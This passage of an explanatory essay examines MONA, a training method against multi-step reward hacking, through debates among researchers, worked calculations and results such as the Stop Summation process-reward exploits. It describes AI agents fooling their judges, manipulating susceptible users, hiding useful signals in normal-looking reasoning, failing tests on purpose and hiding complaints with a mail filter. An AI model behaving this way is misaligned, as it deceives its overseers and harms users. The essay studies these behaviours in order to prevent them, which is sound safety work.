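Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, worried about a more ordinary failure in the comments under the MONA blog post. He sketched how the method might train a general computer-using agent. The agent would take a trillion basic actions of about ten tokens (word fragments) each. For every action, three AI models would write 10,000 tokens of reasoning, one arguing for it, one arguing against it and one judging, and the judge's verdict would be the reward. The judging alone would take 10,000 trillion tokens, a thousand times as many as the actions themselves.

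Kokotajlo asked whether this would "basically hack the judges", producing actions that look good to them but accomplish nothing. If so, the agent might be harmless but a waste of money. Ordinary RL with a reliable task reward is partly protected against this. Suppose a useless step gets a rating of 1.2 and leads to a task reward of 0, while a useful step gets 0.9 and leads to 0.8. Ordinary RL adds the rating to the later reward, so it favours the useful step by 1.7 to 1.2. Myopic optimisation counts only the rating, so it favours the useless step.

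Shah asked for a concrete example, because his answer would depend on the kind of failure. Kokotajlo seemed to be describing a fairly weak agent, and Shah saw no reason for such an agent to hack its judge. He would oversee it with a human, or perhaps a language model, without debate. He expected the overseer to correct occasional mistakes at the next step, as in his restaurant example.

Caleb Biddulph, a co-author of the MONA paper, had independently thought of a scheme much like Kokotajlo's for agents that write long chains of reasoning. He agreed that the scheme depends on the human and the AI debaters together not being too easy to hack. He considered this fairly safe to assume for agents below superhuman level whose reasoning is shorter than a million tokens. Including a person would at least stop the agent from learning to write gibberish that happens to please an AI judge. A sufficiently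 intelligent agent might confuse the rater so much that the ratings no longer have anything to do with useful work. Even then, he argued, a person is harder to fool about a single step than about the result of a task that took weeks.

Biddulph's comparison is fair if the alternative is a person who rates the final result, but it doesn't apply if a reliable program can check that result, as in the calculation above. Shah's point about self-correction also covers only some mistakes. An overseer who approves of the wrong link because they aren't paying attention will probably notice at the next step. But overseers are likely to repeat a mistake that the agent has learned to exploit, because their repeated approval is what made the step more common in training.

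The same reasoning applies to plans that the overseer can't follow. If the overseer approves a plan because it sounds brilliant, myopic optimisation rewards the agent for sounding brilliant, and the plan may be nonsense. Ordinary RL would at least reinforce the incomprehensible plans that bring reward. Under MONA, the overseer has to reject plans they don't understand if they want the agent to be useful as well as safe.

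Language models can mislead the people who rate them. Farquhar and colleagues cite two examples from 2024. Wen and colleagues found that training on human feedback made a model better at convincing people that its answers were right, but no better at the tasks. Williams and colleagues trained chatbots on feedback from simulated users and found that the chatbots learned to manipulate susceptible users while behaving well towards everyone else. The shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues also suggests that models can mislead their raters.

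Williams and colleagues' result is more worrying for a developer who checks an agent by sampling its behaviour. If the agent manipulates only 2% of users, a random sample of 50 conversations contains one with such a user on average, and has a 36% chance of containing none.

### What happens when training pushes too hard

Nobody can rate trillions of actions by hand, so a developer will usually train a model to predict people's ratings. The predicted ratings then contain the model's errors as well as people's own. *Over-optimisation* occurs when an agent's predicted rating keeps rising while the quality of its work falls.

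Suppose the usefulness of the steps an agent might take is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The rating model scores every step correctly except for one in a thousand, which is useless but contains a pattern that makes the model rate it 1.2. The agent tries some number of steps at random and keeps the highest-rated one.

| Steps tried | Chance that the useless step is among them | Average rating of the step kept | Its average usefulness |
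|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1% | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 10% | 1.01 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.13 | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | 1.20 | 0.00 |

Usefulness peaks at about 0.94 when the agent tries around 30 steps. Beyond that, more searching mostly finds the error in the rating model. RL has an effect similar to picking the best of a fixed number of attempts, because it repeatedly makes high-scoring steps more common. The rating model in the example is right 99.9% of the time, so a developer who tests it on a few hundred ordinary steps would probably find no errors.

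Shortening the optimisation horizon doesn't help, because the calculation involves only one step. The developer can stop training earlier, or compare the ratings with a measure the agent never trains on, such as the held-out tests in the MONA test-writing experiment. When no program can check the agent's work, fresh judgements from people who spend far longer on each step could replace the tests, but people can share the rating model's weaknesses.

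### How models exploited step scores in mathematics

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, studied this problem with a process reward model for mathematics. They trained a language model with 7 billion parameters on PRM800K, a large set of human judgements about whether individual solution steps are correct. The trained model was good at identifying correct answers. When used to choose among 1,024 answers to each question, it picked a correct one for 91.6% of the questions in GSM8K and 62.6% of those in MATH, compared with 89.7% and 57.4% for taking the most common answer.

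The same judge did badly when Cheng and colleagues used its scores as rewards. They first trained language models in the usual way, crediting each step with its own score and all later scores. Training collapsed almost immediately, and the models learned to write introductory thoughts about a problem without solving it.

One of their training examples shows how this happens. The model's answer had nine steps, of which the first three were preliminary thinking and the other six an attempted solution with mistakes in it. (They leave out the baseline that training normally subtracts.)

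| Step | Kind of step | Its own score | Credit if training adds up the scores | Credit under the new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Thinking | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.14 |
| 2 | Thinking | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.19 |
| 3 | Thinking | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.23 |
| 4 | Solution | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 |
| 5 | Solution | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 |
| 6 | Solution | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 |
| 7 | Solution | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 |
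| 8 | Solution | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 |
| 9 | Solution | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 |

Adding up the scores makes all three thinking steps more likely and all six solution steps less likely, including step 4, which scored 0.90 but came before several bad steps. The model would have received a higher total, 2.71 instead of 2.54, if it had stopped after step 3 and not attempted a solution.

Cheng and colleagues replaced the sum with the lowest score. Every step up to the worst one gets the worst step's score as its credit, and the steps after that get 0. In practice, they approximate this by multiplying each score r by a weight proportional to e^(−r/T), which is larger for low scores, and then adding up the results as usual. The smaller T is, the closer this comes to using the lowest score alone. With T = 1, as in the last column of the table, all nine steps become less likely, and step 5, the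 first wrong step, drops the most.

With this change, training on step scores reached about the same accuracy as training on checked final answers, in 30% of the training steps. The paper's best model based on Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on step scores plus checked answers for a tenth of the problems. Adding the checked answers further reduced exploitation of the step scores. The model solved 82.5% of the problems in AMC23, a mathematics competition, and averaged 53.3% over five benchmarks.

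These results are also relevant to Shah's question of why a weak agent would hack its judge. The models had at most 7 billion parameters and were far from superhuman, yet they very quickly found a way to exploit a judge of the same size. But the judge was a fixed model with no human involved, and the training added up its scores, which MONA doesn't do.

#### What would change under myopic optimisation

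A myopic agent's credit for each step is only the number in the third column, which removes one reason for the collapse. Step 4 would keep its 0.90 whatever steps followed. The agent also couldn't earn more by padding its answer with high-scoring steps, since a tenth step adds nothing to the credit for the ninth. The same protection kept a myopic agent from tidying its notes forever.

But the agent could still put off the solution. The three thinking steps averaged 0.90, and the six solution steps averaged about −0.03. If the judge keeps giving 0.9 to further thoughts, a myopic agent that is bad at solving the problem earns more reward at each step by thinking again. An overseer asked how much each step helps would see nine thoughts in the record and rate a tenth one low. A judge that only checks whether a step is correct has no reason to rate it low, because a pointless thought can still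 be correct.

Cheng and colleagues observed two other exploits, in which the model gave an answer with only one step or with no real step. They dealt with the one-step answers partly by changing the baseline, the average that training subtracts from a step's credit. Myopic optimisation does not prevent such exploits in general, because the agent makes the choice within a single step. If an empty answer scores 0 and an honest attempt at a hard problem scores −0.3 on average, even a perfectly myopic agent should give the empty answer.

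They also found that the program that checked final answers sometimes marked long, highly repetitive answers as correct, and these false successes could ruin a model within five training updates. Under myopic optimisation, the reward for a correct final answer would reach only the step that contained it, so repetition in earlier steps would be reinforced only if those steps earned approval themselves. If the model wrote everything as one step, however, the reward would reinforce the whole text, including the repetition.

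The same limit weakens the remedy that helped Cheng and colleagues most. In their training, checking an answer corrected the scores of every step that led to it. Under MONA, it would correct only the last step's score. A developer who cuts off later reward to prevent multi-step hacks therefore also loses an easy way to discover that the step scores are wrong.

Using the lowest score is not a substitute for myopic optimisation either, because later scores still affect the reward for earlier steps. In the example with tests and code, the function scores 0.6 if the tests are thorough, and the tests score 0.6 if they are trivial. The lowest score is therefore the same for both choices, and the agent has no reason to prefer either. If the overseer instead rates the trivial tests at 0.7, still below the 0.8 for thorough ones, the lowest score is 0.7 with trivial tests and 0.6 with thorough ones,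 so training favours the hack.

### Helping the overseer judge

Farquhar and colleagues expect developers to combine MONA with methods that make single steps easier to judge. None of their experiments includes an overseer assisted by such methods, so the case for combining them with MONA rests mainly on argument and on results from other kinds of training.

An AI critic could point out flaws in a step before the overseer rates it. Suppose the overseer lowers a rating by 0.5 whenever the critic objects. If the critic objects to 60% of well-argued mail filters and 10% of well-argued proposals to read the invitation, the average rating falls from 0.80 to 0.50 for the filters and from 0.75 to 0.70 for the proposals, which restores the right order. However, the agent will learn whichever version of the filter the critic misses. A critic that always catches nine out of ten versions and never the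 tenth would have an excellent record in tests but give almost no protection after enough training. The tampering detector of Uesato and colleagues failed in this way when an agent trained against it.

A critic that learns along with the agent might find the tenth version. This is part of the idea behind *debate*, one of the proposals Hubinger compared, in which two AI models argue against each other in front of a judge. Shah described it as a way to keep the overseer stronger than the agent, because the judge and one debater together oversee the other debater. A debater who can win by exposing a false claim has a reason to look for one, which makes it harder to persuade the judge of something false. Biddulph thought it would make sense to use copies of the agent as the debaters and the judge, unless they might collude.

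Debate can also bring back a small version of the problem that MONA is meant to solve. If training rewards a debater for the final verdict, an early speech is rewarded when a later one succeeds, so the debater has an incentive to set traps over several speeches. This incentive doesn't extend to what the agent does in the world after the verdict. A developer could remove the incentive by having each side submit a single statement, but then neither side could answer the other's objections.

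Giving the overseer more time to think should help most when a good step looks strange. Filan recalled that Lee Sedol was away from the board when AlphaGo played move 37 in their second game, and that he thought about it for a long time when he came back. Commentators found the move unusual, though they seemed to grasp some of the idea once they had seen it. Lindner suggested that a team of experts debating such a move might well approve of it. But AlphaGo wasn't trying to please anyone watching. If an agent has learned to write convincing arguments, an overseer who spends an extra hour rereading them may end up more convinced but no better informed. The hour is useful if they spend it checking facts the agent didn't supply, but it may do harm if they use it to imagine the future in more detail, as Ngo's supervisor did with the novel.

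The overseer could also compare the actions without seeing the agent's reasons. In the mail filter example, this restores the ratings of 0.70 for reading the invitation and 0.30 for the filter, so the agent gains nothing by arguing. But some reasons are true and important. An overseer who sees only the timetable prefers the 8:15 train to the 9:40, and would learn about the engineering works only from the agent's explanation.

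As a compromise, the overseer can rate the actions first without the agent's reasons and then with them. A large change in an action's rating shows that the second rating depends mostly on the agent's argument. The overseer can then raise the final rating only for claims they have checked. For the 9:40 train, they would open the message about engineering works, which takes a minute once the agent has said where it is. The claim that a filter will keep the inbox tidy is harder to check, and the overseer may have to read the filter's rules to see which messages it hides.

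## Step length, planning horizon and the cost in performance

The designer of a MONA agent has to decide how much the agent does between ratings and how many steps ahead training should look. Longer steps and longer horizons usually make an agent more capable, but they also create more opportunities for reward hacking. For example, an overseer can check a mail filter's rules in a minute if setting up the filter is its own step, but may never notice the filter if setting it up is one of a thousand actions in a longer step.

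### One click, a hundred clicks or an afternoon

Farquhar and colleagues say that most environments have a natural step, such as one turn of a conversation or one request to a web server. For an agent that uses a computer, it might be one click. Strictly speaking, a hundred clicks are a hundred steps, because the agent can react to the page that loads after each one. But a designer can treat them as one long step and give them a single rating that reinforces all of them.

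Suppose the travel agent AI takes an afternoon and 3,000 clicks to arrange travel for all the wedding guests, and six of those clicks set up the mail filter.

| Length of a step | Ratings for the job | What the overseer reads | Where the filter is |
|---|---|---|---|
| One click | 3,000 | One click and the pages before it | Spread over six steps |
| A hundred clicks | 30 | A few pages of actions | Usually in one step, among 94 other clicks |
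| An afternoon | 1 | The whole record, or a summary | In the same step as the late ticket |

If each step lasts an afternoon, myopic optimisation no longer protects against the filter. The reward for a customer who doesn't complain reinforces everything in the step, including the filter, so the training amounts to ordinary RL with one extra rating.

Steps of a hundred clicks protect against some hacks. Suppose a hack takes one click to prepare and a later click to collect the reward. If a new step begins after every hundredth click, two clicks that are ten apart fall into the same step 90% of the time, and two that are eighty apart do so 20% of the time. An agent that can tell where the steps begin could also learn to time its hack so that both clicks fall into the same step.

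Very short steps cause a different problem, because the overseer can't tell whether a single click on "Settings" helps someone get to a wedding. Suppose a hundred clicks together raise the chance of success by 0.2, an average of 0.002 per click. If ratings vary with a standard deviation of 0.2, as in the earlier calculation, it takes about 8 ratings of each to distinguish a useful series of a hundred clicks from a useless one, but about 80,000 of each to distinguish a useful click from a useless one. When Kokotajlo sketched a computer-using agent with actions of about ten tokens, Shah suggested letting it take perhaps a hundred actions per step.

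Lindner told Filan that the goal should be the longest step in which the model can't cause a catastrophe or set up a plan that people couldn't recover from. Farquhar and colleagues also want the step to be no longer than the overseer can judge accurately. These limits may allow long steps for a weak agent but require very short ones for a strongly superhuman agent, and nobody knows how short.

The number of clicks is a poor measure of danger, since an agent can delete a company's records with one click or read timetables for a thousand clicks without harming anyone. It may make more sense to end a step whenever the agent is about to send, buy or delete something. Karnofsky's version of process-based supervision is similar. As Byrnes explains in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*, the AI could think for five hours without internet access and then propose one email, all in one step.

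The AI can't tamper with anything outside during those five hours. But Byrnes worries that rewarding long stretches of thinking would also train the AI to plan, invent strategies and predict its auditors. It could then use those skills to make an email the first move in a harmful plan. If the AI could think only briefly, he wouldn't have this worry, but he would doubt that it could do much useful work.

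Lindner expects developers to choose the step length partly by reasoning about what a model could do in a given time and partly by testing their oversight. For example, they could plant known hacks in records of ten, a hundred and a thousand clicks, and measure how often the overseer lowers its rating. If AI assistance helps the overseer catch hacks in longer records, the steps can be longer.

### Crediting a step with the next few rewards

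A designer can also keep steps short and credit each one with the rewards of the next few steps. Farquhar and colleagues call this *M-step myopia*, but they count M in two ways. Their printed formula adds up M + 1 task rewards, while their description of the Camera Dropbox program equates M = 1 with MONA. In what follows, M is the number of steps whose task rewards count, including the present one. Without discounting, the objective is

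π(sᵢ) = argmaxₐ E[ rᴵ(i) + rᴵ(i+1) + … + rᴵ(i+M−1) + rᴬ(i+M−1) ]

Here rᴵ(j) and rᴬ(j) are the task reward and the approval for step j, and a is the action at step i. The approval for the last step in the window stands in for everything after it. With M = 1, the formula is the MONA objective. If the window reaches the end of the episode, there is nothing left to foresee, so the approval is 0 and the formula gives ordinary RL.

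The approval should count only once. As described, the Camera Dropbox program adds the approval to the reward and then makes M passes of value iteration. Taken literally, this adds up the approvals for all the steps in the window. That makes no difference when M = 1, but with a longer window an agent could again collect approval by tidying its notes. These details seem easy to get wrong, since the paper credits Neel Nanda with finding a subtle problem in earlier descriptions of M-step myopia.

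Discounting reduces the weight of distant rewards without eliminating it. With γ = 0.9, a reward twenty steps away still counts for 12% of its value, so a hack that earns enough can be worthwhile. With a cut-off of M = 5, the rewards for the present step and the next four count in full, and later rewards count for nothing, however large they are.

The guarantee is weaker than it looks, though, because rewards beyond the window can affect what the agent does inside it. For example, suppose a task has three steps and M = 2, setting approval aside. At the second step, the agent can hand in a rough draft for a reward of 0.5, or use an editing program to prepare a better one, which earns 0 at that step and 1 at the third. The window at the second step includes the third, so the agent learns to prepare the better draft. But the window at the first step includes only the first two steps, so the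 first step gets no credit for the better draft. If the agent can delete the editing program at the first step, it will have to hand in the rough draft at the second, and the first step gets credit for 0.5. Training therefore teaches the agent to delete the program.

Neither MONA nor ordinary RL creates this incentive to delete the program. With MONA (M = 1), deleting it earns nothing, and with ordinary RL (M = 3), keeping it leads to 1 instead of 0.5. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that windows longer than one step create complicated dynamics with effects that are hard to predict. They expect the result to be more benign than ordinary RL, but their Camera Dropbox experiments don't test this. The experiments use value iteration with M passes, which plans as if the task ended after M steps and so ignores how the agent's incentives will change once the window moves.

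### How far ahead the agent could look without hacking

Farquhar and colleagues varied M in Camera Dropbox from 1 to the full length of an episode. With exact approval, the agent blocked the camera from more starting positions as M grew.

A hypothetical example shows why. Suppose that, from one starting position, the agent can push in one box in 5 steps, for a total of 1 − 0.05 = 0.95. Blocking the camera and pushing in both boxes takes 14 steps and earns 2 − 0.14 = 1.86. With M = 14, the window includes the reward for the second box, so the hack scores higher. With M = 13, the window includes the reward for at most one box, and approval doesn't make up the difference because it comes from a policy for pushing in only one box, so the intended behaviour scores higher. From other starting positions, the second box takes fewer or more steps to reach, which would explain the gradual increase.

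On larger grids, both the intended behaviour and the hack took more steps, and the overall pattern stayed much the same. In another version, the researchers used four partly transparent boxes, and the agent needed one, two or three of them to block the camera. The more boxes it needed, the further ahead it could look without hacking. Farquhar and colleagues take this to mean that longer steps are safe where hacks are more complicated. They add that a designer won't normally know how complicated the hacks are and will have to estimate cautiously.

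Camera Dropbox is also a convenient case because the hack takes longer than the honest task, so some values of M are large enough to help with the task but too small to reward the hack. The programming task has no such value. Writing tests and then code takes two steps whether the agent is honest or not, so M = 2 is already ordinary RL. The mail filter case is harder still, because setting up the filter and buying a late ticket takes far fewer clicks than finding a good connection. A horizon long enough to reward the honest search would also reward the filter, so the incentive to search has to come from approval.

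### When looking further ahead gives a worse result

A longer horizon doesn't always bring a higher return, even with perfect optimisation. Farquhar and colleagues give an example in which the agent chooses between an upper and a lower path and has no further choices. Looking one step ahead leads to a total return of 91, and looking two steps ahead leads to −91. Rewards of 1, −10 and 100 on the upper path and −1, 10 and −100 on the lower path produce these totals:

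| Steps the agent looks ahead | Upper path | Lower path | Choice | Final return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 | Upper | 91 |
| 2 | 1 − 10 = −9 | −1 + 10 = 9 | Lower | −91 |
| 3 | −9 + 100 = 91 | 9 − 100 = −91 | Upper | 91 |

The one-step agent picks the better path by luck, because that path also begins better. The two-step agent sees the bad middle of that path but not its end. An agent is guaranteed the best return only if it looks ahead to the end.

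The table doesn't include approval, which can help the agent only if the overseer foresees the last reward. The overseer can then give the second step an approval of 100 on the upper path and −100 on the lower one. This makes the two-step totals 91 and −91, so the agent chooses correctly.

The same example shows that a shorter horizon can sometimes lead to more hacking. If the 100 comes from a hack that the designer didn't anticipate, the one-step agent finds the hack by chance and the two-step agent avoids it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore treat "a longer horizon means more reward and more hacking" as a rule of thumb. Proving it would require strong assumptions about the environments an agent might meet.

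### Plans that earn no approval

A MONA agent doesn't learn a plan if its advantages lie beyond the horizon and the overseer can't foresee them. This applies to brilliant ideas as well as harmful hacks. Farquhar and colleagues think AlphaGo's move 37 would have been difficult, perhaps impossible, to learn with MONA, because the foresight behind it surprised human experts.

Filan thought move 37 might not be the best example. A strong amateur would probably have given it a low rating, but a top professional in 2016 might have seen its value after some thought. He found the Go programs' strange opening moves a more convincing example, because people often need to see about ten more moves, in a game of around 200, to understand them.

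This suggests a use for a moderate horizon. With M = 10, training would credit an opening move with the overseer's approval of the move made nine moves later. The agent could then learn an opening that looks bad at first but good soon afterwards, while the result of the game, about 190 moves away, would still have no direct effect on the opening move. However, training would depend partly on outcomes, because the overseer judges a position that the agent has already reached. This is harmless in Go, but an agent that works with people's mailboxes could hide a lot from the overseer in ten steps.

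MONA's effect on performance also depends on the measure. In the three main environments, it lowered the measured reward but improved performance on the intended goal. Lindner told Filan he thought MONA might plausibly even improve performance in the near term. He did not claim that it could match outcome-based RL if developers got lucky or had specified the reward well. He hoped MONA could produce agents that are clearly superhuman and good enough to automate AI alignment research, though he found it very hard to say how capable they could become.

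Filan asked whether MONA would make training cheaper, since the algorithm has less to compute when it doesn't pass reward back to earlier steps. Lindner agreed in principle but expected providing the approval to cost more than this saved. But MONA agents may need fewer attempts, because they find good first steps more easily.

Other methods also give up measured reward for safety. Developers often use *regularisation*, which penalises an agent for moving too far from its original policy. Farquhar and colleagues object that this distance is not directly related to how dangerous the new behaviour is or how hard it is to supervise. *Quantilization*, proposed by Jessica Taylor, has an agent aim to do fairly well instead of as well as possible. Filan guessed that it would perform better than MONA but be harder to set up, since nobody knows whether, say, the 99th percentile of reward already consists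 of hacks. Lindner saw no clear winner in theory, because both methods have a setting that trades performance for safety, and he wanted to see them compared experimentally.

### Why Byrnes expects the cost to be very high

Byrnes expects the loss in performance for advanced AI to be so large that the agent might not get anything significant done. He thinks the comparison with an employee who doesn't care about the company is too generous. Even a lazy employee knows that somebody will read the email they are writing and that they will see their boss again next week. Training rewards a MONA agent for writing the email that looks best when it is reviewed, so the agent has no reason to care whether anybody reads it afterwards.

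One of his objections is that the overseer may know too little about the project to judge a proposal. Suppose an AI that is designing an aeroplane proposes to ask the bolt supplier at what temperature the factory tempers its steel. The question may be excellent, but the overseer can't tell without understanding the design, which the AI has spent weeks on. The overseer has to pick this proposal out from a thousand or a million that sound much the same, rather than just confirm that it is sensible, because the agent has no reason to prefer the useful one except the overseer's approval.

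Suppose, for illustration, that only 1 of 1,000 proposals is useful, and that the overseer always recognises it but also judges 1% of the others useful. Training then rewards about eleven proposals equally, although only one advances the project. If only one in a million were useful, training would also reward about 10,000 useless ones. Byrnes concludes that the overseer may have to redo much of the project to rate a single step.

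His second objection is about gathering information. An AI working on laser sensors says it is unsure about the legal limits and wants to buy a safety standard for $225. The purchase makes sense if the AI doesn't know the limits. But it may know them already, and training rewards it for whatever explanation earns the best rating, true or not. The overseer can check whether they themselves would be unsure, but they may know more or less than the AI. So the AI learns to ask for information that an overseer would expect it to need, which may not be what it needs.

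Myopic optimisation may offer a partial answer to this objection. The overseer could first give the AI a test on laser safety and reward it only for correct answers. An agent trained with ordinary RL might fail on purpose if that made it easier to get approval for the purchase later. A myopic agent gains nothing by failing, because the later approval doesn't count towards its reward for the test. But somebody has to know which questions to ask and what the right answers are, so this works better for published standards than for the AI's own discoveries.

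Shah replied to Kokotajlo that an overseer who sees the task's history can correct mistakes at the next step, and this reply also applies to the first objection. But Shah expressly took no position on how such an agent would compare with one trained on outcomes. His example of booking a table requires little background knowledge, so it offers little evidence about designing an aeroplane.

A more general reply is that most of the agent's proposals should be reasonable before this training begins, because a language model has already learned from people who ask suppliers sensible questions. The agent therefore doesn't choose blindly among a million proposals, and the overseer has to choose among a few good ones. Byrnes himself warns that his argument assumes an AI that learns mostly by RL, somewhat as a human brain learns during its lifetime, and may not apply to language models. For the AI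 systems of the time, he thought the method might not reduce performance and might even improve it. The disagreement is therefore partly about how much of a future agent's skill will come from human examples and how much from its own trial and error.

### Doing better than an overseer who picks the actions

If the overseer is an AI model, a designer could skip the training and let the overseer choose every action. MONA is worthwhile only if the trained agent is faster, cheaper or better than the overseer would be.

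An agent that has learned from an overseer's comparisons can easily be faster than the overseer, because it can act immediately. An overseer who takes ten minutes to compare the options for each action needs more than two weeks of uninterrupted work to choose 3,000 actions.

The agent can also outperform the overseer if recognising a good step is easier than thinking of one. Suppose an overseer acting alone would think of the best plan and use it in 5% of cases, but prefers it to the alternative in 80% of comparisons once they see it. An agent that occasionally tries this plan and trains on many independent comparisons can learn to use it nearly always, because the overseer's mistakes average out. The policy improvement theorem gives a similar result for an expert's ratings. But an overseer who can list twenty options and compare them may also find the plan, so a fair test would let them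 do this.

The MONA experiments don't settle the question, because none of the agents surpassed an overseer by learning from that overseer's approval alone. In the loan and programming tasks, the agents also learned from the task reward, and in Camera Dropbox the approval came from a policy that already did the task perfectly. Farquhar and colleagues also report no comparison between the agents and an overseer who picks the actions.

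### What developers reward instead

Developers who train language models to reason have had good results with rewards for the final answer. In its 2025 report on the reasoning model R1, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek listed process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts. The company found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to determine whether a step was correct. Automatic labels were not good enough, while manual labeling did not scale. DeepSeek also reported that using a model to score the steps led to reward hacking, and that retraining that model complicated the process. For mathematics and programming, it relied mainly on rules that checked the final result.

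MONA would face the same difficulties with defining and rating steps. Myopic optimisation also leaves DeepSeek's hacking problem largely unsolved, because an agent can exploit a faulty score within a single step. But DeepSeek wanted better answers to problems that a program can check, where there is little reason to distrust the outcome, so its report isn't a test of MONA.

Developers who reward individual steps mostly still optimise the sum of those rewards. Lindner told Filan in June 2025 that this is what people typically mean when they mention process supervision for reasoning models.

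Lindner also thought that reasoning models might develop a problem like the one in the loan task. These models write a long chain of thought before they answer, and the reward often comes only at the end. If odd text in the chain of thought helps a model reach a rewarded answer, training reinforces it. Developers could add a reward for reasoning that looks good, but the model might then hide the useful signals in normal-looking sentences, as the ordinary loan agents did. He wanted researchers to study this in real reasoning models.

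He said developers could let an agent work for an hour and then judge whether it has a good approach to the problem, instead of letting it work for a day and rating the result. This is easy to add to existing training, because someone only has to stop the agent earlier and read its work. It counts as MONA only if the result at the end of the day doesn't also reinforce the first hour's work.

Kokotajlo asked why companies hadn't already built computer-using agents this way if the method worked. Shah, who works at one of these companies, declined to speculate in public, but he didn't believe that AI companies were already doing everything that would help them. He also said that MONA often lowers the measured reward and that he saw little serious reward hacking at the time, so a company would have given up reward for little benefit.

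### When the method becomes worth its cost

Farquhar and colleagues gave similar advice in January 2025, telling developers to improve their monitoring first. They made an exception for developers who care a great deal about a particular safety property, can't tolerate even rare hidden failures, and don't trust their monitor to catch them all. They also said MONA might become necessary, though not sufficient, for example if models look capable of copying themselves, or if people can't patch agents, either because the agents resist or because too many copies are running in too many places.

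This advice depends on patching still working, which becomes less likely the longer an agent works between checks and the more access it has.

Giving up some performance to prevent hacks can make sense even if nobody has observed any, because a hack can go unnoticed in every individual run and still affect the average. Suppose a programming agent learns to leave out error checks because its programs then run slightly faster. The programs fail more often in use, and the company blames the difficulty of anticipating everything. If it also trained an agent with MONA, it could compare how many later faults came from each agent's code. A clear difference would be evidence of a problem that no reviewer had spotted.

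Such a comparison would also give developers practice. A company's first attempt at rating an agent's steps will probably produce a poor agent, so MONA will be of little help to a company that first tries it after a serious failure. Still, a developer with a limited budget could, for example, use a weaker model where one will do or restrict what the agent can access. These may be better investments until somebody shows that MONA costs little or prevents serious hacks that other methods miss.

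Incidents with real agents are important evidence about the danger, but they don't automatically support MONA. If an agent searches for the program that computes its score, ordinary RL may have taught it to do so by crediting the search with a higher score later on. But the agent may also have picked up the habit from human writing, received a high rating for the search itself, or followed a careless instruction. MONA removes only the first of these causes. A record of the agent's actions, even with its written reasoning, usually can't show which cause was at work. To find out, the developer would have to train two copies of the model on the same tasks with the same feedback, pass later reward back to earlier steps in only one of them, and see whether the other still searches for the program.
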